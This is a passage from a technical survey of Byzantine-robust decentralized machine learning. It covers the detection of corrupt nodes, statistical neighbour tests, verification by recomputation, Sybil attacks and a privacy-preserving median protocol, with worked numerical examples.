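The two groups can separate even when every node's data come from the same distribution. In another test on the same kind of network, again with no corrupt nodes, He and colleagues trained a larger neural network on CIFAR-10 with data distributed in this way. With the trimmed mean and the geometric median, averaging the models within either group produced a model that was more than 80 per cent accurate, but averaging all 20 models produced one that was less than 30 per cent accurate.

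Each group had found a different good model. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and averaging two of them can produce a very poor model. Testing each group separately would not have revealed this failure. Neither would the MNIST test with shared digits, in which the trimmed mean and the geometric median had looked as good as plain gossip.

At a server, every honest gradient refers to the same x, so a large distance between two gradients has to come from noise, different data or corruption. On a network, two honest nodes may also differ because they received different models in earlier rounds. Once their models separate a little, a rule based on distance is more likely to make the nodes discard each other's models, which then separate further. The distance between the models then mainly reflects how long the nodes have gone without exchanging anything. BALANCE, the first test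 in UBAR and nearest-neighbour averaging all depend on that distance, though the complete network in nearest-neighbour averaging gives honest nodes many more chances to keep their models close.

### What moves unchanged

Local momentum needs no change on a network, because each node computes it from its own past gradients. In the training method of He and colleagues, each honest node updates its running average of gradients, moves its model a step against that average, and then exchanges models with its neighbours. Momentum helps even if no node is corrupt. He and colleagues prove a slightly faster convergence rate for gossip with momentum than the best earlier result for gossip without it. The gain is largest when gradients are noisy and the required accuracy is high.

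With a network, as with a server, heterogeneity imposes a lower bound of order αζ², where α is the corrupt share of the nodes. The bound still holds because a corrupt node that behaves like an honest node with unusual data sends the same messages in both settings.

But momentum cannot make up for a missing majority among the neighbours or for a link that the aggregation rule ignores. In the MNIST test on two groups, the nodes used momentum with a coefficient of 0.9, and the robust rules still stopped at 50 per cent.

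## Identifying corrupt nodes and checking their work, 2015 to 2026

Most of the defences so far limit how much a corrupt node can influence its neighbours in each round, but don't identify it. If the honest nodes could identify it, they could cut its links and go back to plain gossip, which worked on the two groups joined by one link, where the robust rules failed.

### Nodes that report on one another

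*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018; first circulated in 2015) studies which networks make it possible to identify corrupt nodes. In its model, every node reports whether each of its neighbours is honest or corrupt. Honest nodes always report the truth. Corrupt nodes can report anything, including the truth about some neighbours to appear credible. A single party collects all the reports and tries to classify the nodes.

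Preparata, Metze and Chien introduced the model in 1967 so that the components of a computer could test one another. They showed that finding all t corrupt nodes requires at least t nodes to report on each node. If 100 of 1,000 nodes may be corrupt, each node needs at least 100 neighbours. Alon and colleagues aim to classify almost all nodes rather than all of them, which requires only a fixed number of neighbours per node, however large the network.

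The network must be a good expander, which means that no large part of it is easy to cut off. For n nodes and a small number δ, they require two properties:

- Any group of at most 2δn nodes has more neighbours outside the group than it has members.
- At least one link joins any two groups if one has at least δn members and the other at least n/4.

Random networks have both properties if every node has the same number of neighbours and that number is large enough. The required number is proportional to 1/δ.

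Suppose 511 of 1,000 nodes are honest and δ is 0.01. The collector keeps only the links between nodes that call each other honest, which splits the network into clusters. Each cluster is entirely honest or entirely corrupt, because an honest node never calls a corrupt one honest.

Honest neighbours always vouch for each other, so every link between honest nodes survives. If the honest clusters could be sorted into two groups of at least ten nodes each, the larger group would have more than 250 nodes, and by the second property a link would join the groups. That link would already have merged two of the clusters, so no such sorting is possible. One cluster must therefore contain at least 501 of the 511 honest nodes. Only 489 nodes are corrupt, so a cluster of 501 must be honest, and the collector can trust its nodes' reports, which classify all their neighbours. By the second property, fewer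 than ten nodes are left unclassified.

With 501 honest nodes and 499 corrupt ones, the corrupt nodes can form a rival cluster of almost the same size. The reports still contain enough information to identify the honest cluster, but Alon and colleagues prove that doing so is NP-hard. If exactly half the nodes are corrupt, no method can tell the two halves apart, because they can accuse each other in identical ways.

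### How a grid hides every honest node

On networks that are easy to cut, a few corrupt nodes can make it impossible to identify any honest node with certainty. Suppose the corrupt nodes are a set S whose removal breaks the network into small blocks, together with all the nodes in one of those blocks. The nodes in every block report each other as honest and their neighbours in S as corrupt, while the nodes in S report all others as corrupt. The collector receives the same reports whichever block is corrupt, so it cannot be certain that any node is honest.

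In a square grid of a million nodes, nine full rows and nine full columns contain 17,919 nodes and divide the rest into 100 blocks of at most 10,000 nodes each. An attacker who holds these rows and columns and one block controls 2.8 per cent of the network, which is enough to prevent anyone from identifying even one honest node with certainty. Alon and colleagues prove the same for every network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links, and the share the attacker needs shrinks as the network grows.

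Most real networks are neither grids nor good expanders. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) considers the smallest number of corrupt nodes that can prevent the collector from identifying any honest node in a given network. If the attacker has at most half that number, a fast method finds at least one honest node, even if the collector doesn't know the number. The attacker's task is harder. Under a conjecture called the small set expansion hypothesis, no fast method can always find a set of nodes to corrupt that is within a constant factor of the smallest. A fast method can find a set within a factor of order log n of the smallest, where n is the number of nodes in the network.

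### Wrong reports and a trusted collector

These results assume that honest nodes never make a mistake about a neighbour and that one uncorrupted party receives every report. Jin and colleagues concede that both assumptions may fail in practice.

If an honest node mistakenly vouches for even one corrupt neighbour that vouches back, their clusters merge, and the collector declares the whole corrupt cluster honest. During training, nodes have little basis for a correct report, because a false loss can be undetectable and tests on a node's own data can reject honest neighbours.

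The collector is in effect a trusted server. The nodes could instead forward all the reports to one another, but the connectivity limit on unsigned relaying would then apply. With ten neighbours per node, that limit allows at most four corrupt nodes in a network of any size, although the classification itself can tolerate corruption in nearly half of the nodes. If nodes sign their reports, nobody can alter them on the way, and each honest node can do the classification itself.

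### A statistical test for neighbours

In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each node tests its neighbours once, cuts the links from those that fail, and then trains with the rest. The method doesn't use a collector.

Training starts with an existing robust method, which brings the honest models close together. Each node j then takes data it has set aside, divides them at random into two halves, and computes a gradient on each half. It sends both gradients, gⱼ⁽¹⁾ and gⱼ⁽²⁾, to its neighbours. Node i combines the first gradients of all its neighbours into a robust estimate of the mean, ĝᵢ, and gives each neighbour the score

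Sᵢⱼ = (gⱼ⁽¹⁾ − ĝᵢ)ᵀ Ωᵢ (gⱼ⁽²⁾ − ĝᵢ),

where the matrix Ωᵢ rescales the gradients or picks out their main directions. In the simplest version, the score is the plain dot product of the two differences.

If the neighbour is honest, both differences are mostly noise. Since they come from separate data, their product is as likely to be negative as positive. If the neighbour's data come from another distribution, both differences point the same way and the product is large. For example, with one parameter and ĝᵢ = 3, an honest neighbour might send 3.4 and 2.8, which gives a score of 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08. A neighbour with corrupted data might send 5 and 5.2, which gives a score of 2 × 2.2 = 4.4.

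The node sets its threshold from the negative scores. Because honest scores are symmetric around zero, the number of scores at or below −r estimates how many honest neighbours have scores of at least r. The node picks the smallest r for which

(number of scores ≤ −r) / (number of scores ≥ r) ≤ α,

where α is the share of mistakes it will accept among the neighbours it cuts off. Suppose α is 0.2 and eight honest neighbours score −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, while four corrupt ones score 3.1, 3.8, 4.4 and 5. Just above r = 0.6, one score lies on the negative side and five on the positive side, and the ratio is 0.2. The node cuts off five neighbours, all four corrupt ones and the honest one with 0.8. This method needs no p-values, which become unreliable when a model has many parameters and each node has few examples.

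Cutting links gives the honest nodes unequal influence, the same problem that biased local filtering. Here the nodes use gossip to estimate their shares of the influence, and each divides its gradient step by its own share. A node with half as much influence as another takes steps twice as long, so all the honest losses count equally. If the test has caught every corrupt neighbour and the honest nodes are still connected, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√(|H|T), the same rate as ordinary training with no corrupt nodes, and no error is left over.

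Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 150 nodes, a fifth of them corrupt, with each pair linked with probability one half. For the first phase they used one of the robust rules UBAR, BALANCE or IOS, which removes outliers step by step. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MNIST, first when the honest nodes used the robust rule throughout, then when they switched to the new method.

| First-phase rule | Corrupted images | Random gradients | Reversed gradients |
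| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBAR | 93.3 → 97.2 | 93.3 → 97.4 | 93.0 → 97.6 |
| IOS | 95.2 → 97.4 | 76.3 → 96.9 | 10.9 → 97.4 |
| BALANCE | 86.5 → 97.1 | 97.3 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 97.3 |

The honest nodes identified all their corrupt neighbours in all nine cases. The target share of honest nodes among those they cut off was about 20 per cent, and the actual share was mostly lower but reached 39.9 per cent in one case. BALANCE alone did just as well against two of the three attacks. UBAR and IOS need an estimate of the number of corrupt neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the two methods' weaker results to errors in that estimate.

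The theory guarantees little at this scale. When few of a node's neighbours are corrupt, the bound on how many honest neighbours it may lose is 2(ln m)³ for a network of m nodes. For 150 nodes, this bound is about 250, which is more than the number of nodes in the network.

Missing a single corrupt neighbour can also ruin the training, because the last phase has no defence. When 10 per cent of the nodes were corrupt and sent reversed gradients, 99.9 per cent of the honest nodes identified all their corrupt neighbours after a first phase with IOS, yet accuracy was only 78.8 per cent. With 135 honest nodes and five runs, 99.9 per cent corresponds to one node failing in one run, and the accuracy is roughly what four good runs and one collapsed run would average.

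Byzantine nodes could cause such misses deliberately. The theorems assume that a corrupt node computes both gradients from the same bad data and that its average gradient differs clearly from the honest one, but a Byzantine node can send any two vectors. In the example with ĝᵢ = 3, it could send 5 and 1, which gives a score of 2 × (−2) = −4. If a thirteenth neighbour did this in the threshold example, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 4, and the test would miss both that neighbour and the corrupt neighbours with scores of 3.1 and 3.8. A corrupt node could also behave honestly until the test is over. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repeated tests would work against corrupt nodes whose behaviour changes.

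### When an honest node's data are unusual

The test measures whether a neighbour's data differ, on the assumption that honest nodes' data do not. If a children's hospital trains with general hospitals, both halves of its records push its gradients in the same direction, so the hospital gets a high score. More data make this mistake more certain, because the noise shrinks and the difference stays. The other nodes then cut the link, and the final model does not reflect the children's hospital's data. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of data that differ between honest nodes for future work.

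*Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of nodes with suspicious gradients by giving them smaller step sizes instead of removing them. The theory allows honest nodes to have different kinds of inputs, as long as the relation between inputs and correct outputs is the same everywhere. The children's hospital could take part if the same symptoms pointed to the same illness at every age. All the honest expected losses then share a minimiser, which is again a form of redundancy. The method covers only corrupt nodes that follow the algorithm on corrupted data, since a Byzantine node could ignore its assigned step size.

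### Repeating someone else's work

If the data are public, nodes need not guess from statistics whether a gradient is genuine, because they can compute it again. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, build a protocol without a server on this idea, for groups that pool their computers to train one large model. It requires that fewer than half the nodes are corrupt and that every node can reach every other. Each round includes these steps:

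1. A public random seed determines which examples each node must use, so there is only one correct gradient for each node.
2. Every node broadcasts a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
3. The nodes combine their gradients with centred clipping, which limits the damage from false ones.
4. They jointly draw random numbers that the corrupt nodes can neither predict nor influence. The numbers select a few validators and assign each of them one node to check.
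5. Each validator recomputes that node's gradient instead of doing new work of its own, and accuses the node if the result does not match.
6. After an accusation, all the others repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two was lying.

Suppose validators check five of 100 nodes in each round and four fifths of the validators are honest. A node that cheats in every round has a 4 per cent chance of being caught each time, so its chance of lasting 50 rounds is 13 per cent. A node that cheats less often lasts longer but does less harm. The checks use 5 per cent of the computing power.

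To avoid using a server, the nodes cut each gradient into as many parts as there are nodes, and each node combines one part for everybody. A node could return a false result, so the nodes check the results. If the result of centred clipping is correct, the shortened differences between the received vectors and the result add up to zero. After the results are fixed, the nodes draw a random direction, and each broadcasts the component of its own shortened difference in that direction, which is a single number. If these numbers do not add up to zero, the result was false. With d parameters and n nodes, each node sends about d + n² numbers in total. For a billion parameters and 100 nodes, the checks add only about 10,000 numbers.

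Some violations leave no proof. For example, if one node claims that another never sent its data, the rest cannot tell which is at fault. Gorbunov and colleagues let any node remove another, but only if it leaves too. Honest nodes use this only against corrupt ones, so each such removal eliminates at least one corrupt node, and honest nodes stay in the majority if they began in it.

A corrupt node cannot use an undetectable false loss here because no node has a loss of its own. This is also the method's main restriction, since hospitals, for example, cannot let strangers recompute gradients on their patients' records.

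### Training runs open to strangers

Language models suit such checks because much of their training text is public. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Anyone with a suitable graphics processor could join, but only to generate attempts. Trusted machines checked these, computed the gradients and updated the model, so this was a server setting in which untrusted nodes supplied the attempts.

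The most likely fraud in such a run is cutting computation, for example by generating the text with a smaller model. The main check, TOPLOC, requires each worker to send a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens (word fragments). A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its internal values with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating, because the model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The fingerprints tolerate small rounding differences between processors, which would change an ordinary hash. Making them slows the worker by only about 1 per cent.

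TOPLOC alone would miss a worker that writes the text with a small model and runs the large one only to make the fingerprints. The large model would assign low probabilities to many of the small model's tokens, so the validators also check how probable the chosen tokens were. Workers might also end answers early to save computation, so an answer must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. A formula based on the worker's address and the current step determines the questions, so workers cannot pick easy ones.

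These checks are better at catching lazy workers than hostile ones. Workers run the tests that score programming answers, and the only check the paper lists on the reported scores is that they lie within set bounds. A worker could apparently generate a text correctly and report a false score for it. It could also generate several correct answers and submit the one that does the most harm.

More recent training runs let strangers contribute to the model's parameters directly. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links, with nodes free to join and leave. Nodes exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them more than 146-fold. At two bytes per parameter, that compression reduces an update from 144 gigabytes to about one. Because exchanges are infrequent, each update sums up many training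 steps, and recomputing it takes a lot of computation because a validator would have to repeat them all.

*Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics processors, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each node held only one stage of the model, and nobody had all of it. A validator would need a stage's parameters to recompute a node's work, along with the values sent by the previous stage, which might be false.

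### One actor with many identities

When anyone can join, one person can register many nodes, which is called a Sybil attack. If 990 honest people and ten attackers take part, and each attacker opens 100 accounts, the attackers hold 1,000 of the 1,990 nodes, more than half. The attack defeats the median, trimming, the classification of nodes from reports, and every other method whose guarantee depends on the number of corrupt nodes. On a sparse network, it can succeed by placing enough identities around one honest node.

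A banned attacker can also come back under a new identity. If the rules let a node remove another by leaving itself, an attacker who can create identities at will can use one to remove each honest node until none is left. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore add a heuristic for admitting new nodes during training, meant to resist attackers with limited computing power. If every identity has to do real work, an attacker needs as much computing power as all the nodes it imitates, so the limit on corrupt nodes becomes a limit on the attacker's share of the computing power. This limit is harder to exceed, but an attacker who can rent enough machines can still do so.

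Trusted validators are much less vulnerable to false accounts because they judge each piece of work separately, so the accounts cannot outvote them. But in INTELLECT-2 the questions depend on the worker's address, so an actor with many addresses could still gain some advantage by working only under those that are assigned convenient questions.

### Robust rules and private messages

Filtering, testing and recomputing all require someone to see what a node sent, and a gradient can reveal a lot about the data it was computed from. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and others that reconstruct training examples from gradients.

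Secure aggregation prevents this by using cryptography to reveal only the sum of the messages, but the server then cannot filter out individual false messages. In the server example, the seven gradients add up to (49, 0), and the server cannot tell from that sum that two of them are false.

Even a sum can reveal something about one participant, so many systems add random noise to achieve differential privacy. This means that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only by one participant's data, and any set S of possible outputs of a method M,

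Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that an observer learns almost nothing about any one participant. Each node can add the noise to its own message without cryptography, but this spreads out the honest messages and makes false ones harder to detect. Adding noise once, after the messages are combined, does far less damage. Without a trusted server, however, the nodes have to combine the messages and generate the noise without any node seeing the others' messages or the noise.

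### A median from secret counts

Giskard, a protocol by Touat and colleagues, finds the median in each coordinate by counting. The nodes agree on a range that contains all the values and repeatedly halve it. At each step, every node answers 1 if its own value is at most the midpoint and 0 otherwise. If more than half the nodes answer 1, the median lies in the lower half of the range.

The first coordinates of the seven gradients were 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 27. Starting from a range of −32 to 32, and leaving out the noise, the search goes as follows:

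| Midpoint | Nodes that answer 1 | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 32 |
| 16 | 6 | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 to 4 |

The result is 3.5, within half a unit of the median, 4. A corrupt node can change each count by at most one, whatever value it claims to hold.

To keep its answer secret, each node splits it into random-looking shares and gives one to each member of a small committee. A few shares reveal nothing about the answer, which can be recovered only by combining enough of them. The committee can total its nodes' answers by adding the shares, without learning any individual answer. It first checks each answer b by computing b(1 − b), also using shares. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other answer with zero. The committees form a tree and pass their totals upwards, again as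 shares. The top committee adds noise that its members generate jointly, reveals the noisy count and announces the next midpoint.

The median would tolerate corruption of up to half the nodes, but the committees work only if fewer than a quarter of the nodes are corrupt, because random selection must leave enough honest members in every committee. With 100 nodes, 24 of them corrupt, and no noise, the result for one parameter differs from the honest average by at most 1.7 standard deviations plus half the width of the final range.

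### What Giskard costs

Giskard's main advantage is that it spreads the work. If a single committee collected all the answers, its members would have to handle messages from every node. Touat and colleagues estimate from a model that the busiest node in a network of a million sends and receives 722 times less with Giskard's tree than with a single committee when 1 per cent of the nodes are corrupt, and about 14 times less when 20 per cent are. The tree's total traffic is slightly higher.

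With a million nodes, a tenth of them corrupt, the busiest node still handles 1.99 terabytes to find the median of one number per node in ten steps. Nearly nine tenths of this traffic is for the noise. Transferring it all at one gigabit per second takes over four hours. The traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so in one training round for a small model with 100,000 parameters, the busiest node would handle about 200,000 terabytes.

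The noise also grows with the size of the model, because its variance in each count is proportional to the total number of counts, which is the number of rounds times the number of parameters times the steps per median. For a million parameters, 100 rounds and ten steps, with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 18,000. That is tolerable with a million nodes, but with 10,000 it exceeds the largest possible count. An ε of 10 is also a weak privacy guarantee, since it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of 22,000.

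Touat and colleagues tested Giskard's accuracy without the cryptography. In one simulation, 11,850 nodes, 24 per cent of them corrupt, learned to recognise handwritten characters under four attacks and three levels of privacy. In 11 of the 12 cases, Giskard was more accurate than two methods in which every node adds its own noise. When corrupt nodes reversed the signs of their vectors, its accuracy stayed near 91 per cent at every privacy level, about 56 percentage points ahead of both methods at ε = 10. Against the small reversed vectors from *Fall of Empires*, it reached 63.1 per cent at ε = 100, compared with 16 and 10 per cent for the others, but the formal privacy guarantee at that ε offers practically no protection.

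A second test, without noise, used 100 nodes, 25 of them corrupt, and varied how much the honest nodes' data differed. It included CAF, a form of spectral filter, for comparison. The table gives the percentage accuracy under the attack from *Fall of Empires*.

| Data on different nodes | MNIST, Giskard | MNIST, CAF | CIFAR-10, Giskard | CIFAR-10, CAF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost alike | 97 | 99 | 57 | 70 |
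| Moderately different | 96 | 99 | 21 | 59 |
| Very different | 18 | 97 | 11 | 29 |

Giskard inherits the median's weakness when honest nodes differ. CAF handles these differences much better, but Touat and colleagues consider its repeated calculations too demanding to carry out on secret shares.

Giskard is also unsuitable for networks where nodes can communicate only with their neighbours. It selects committee members at random from the whole network, so any node may have to reach any other. It assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that every participant has a verified key.
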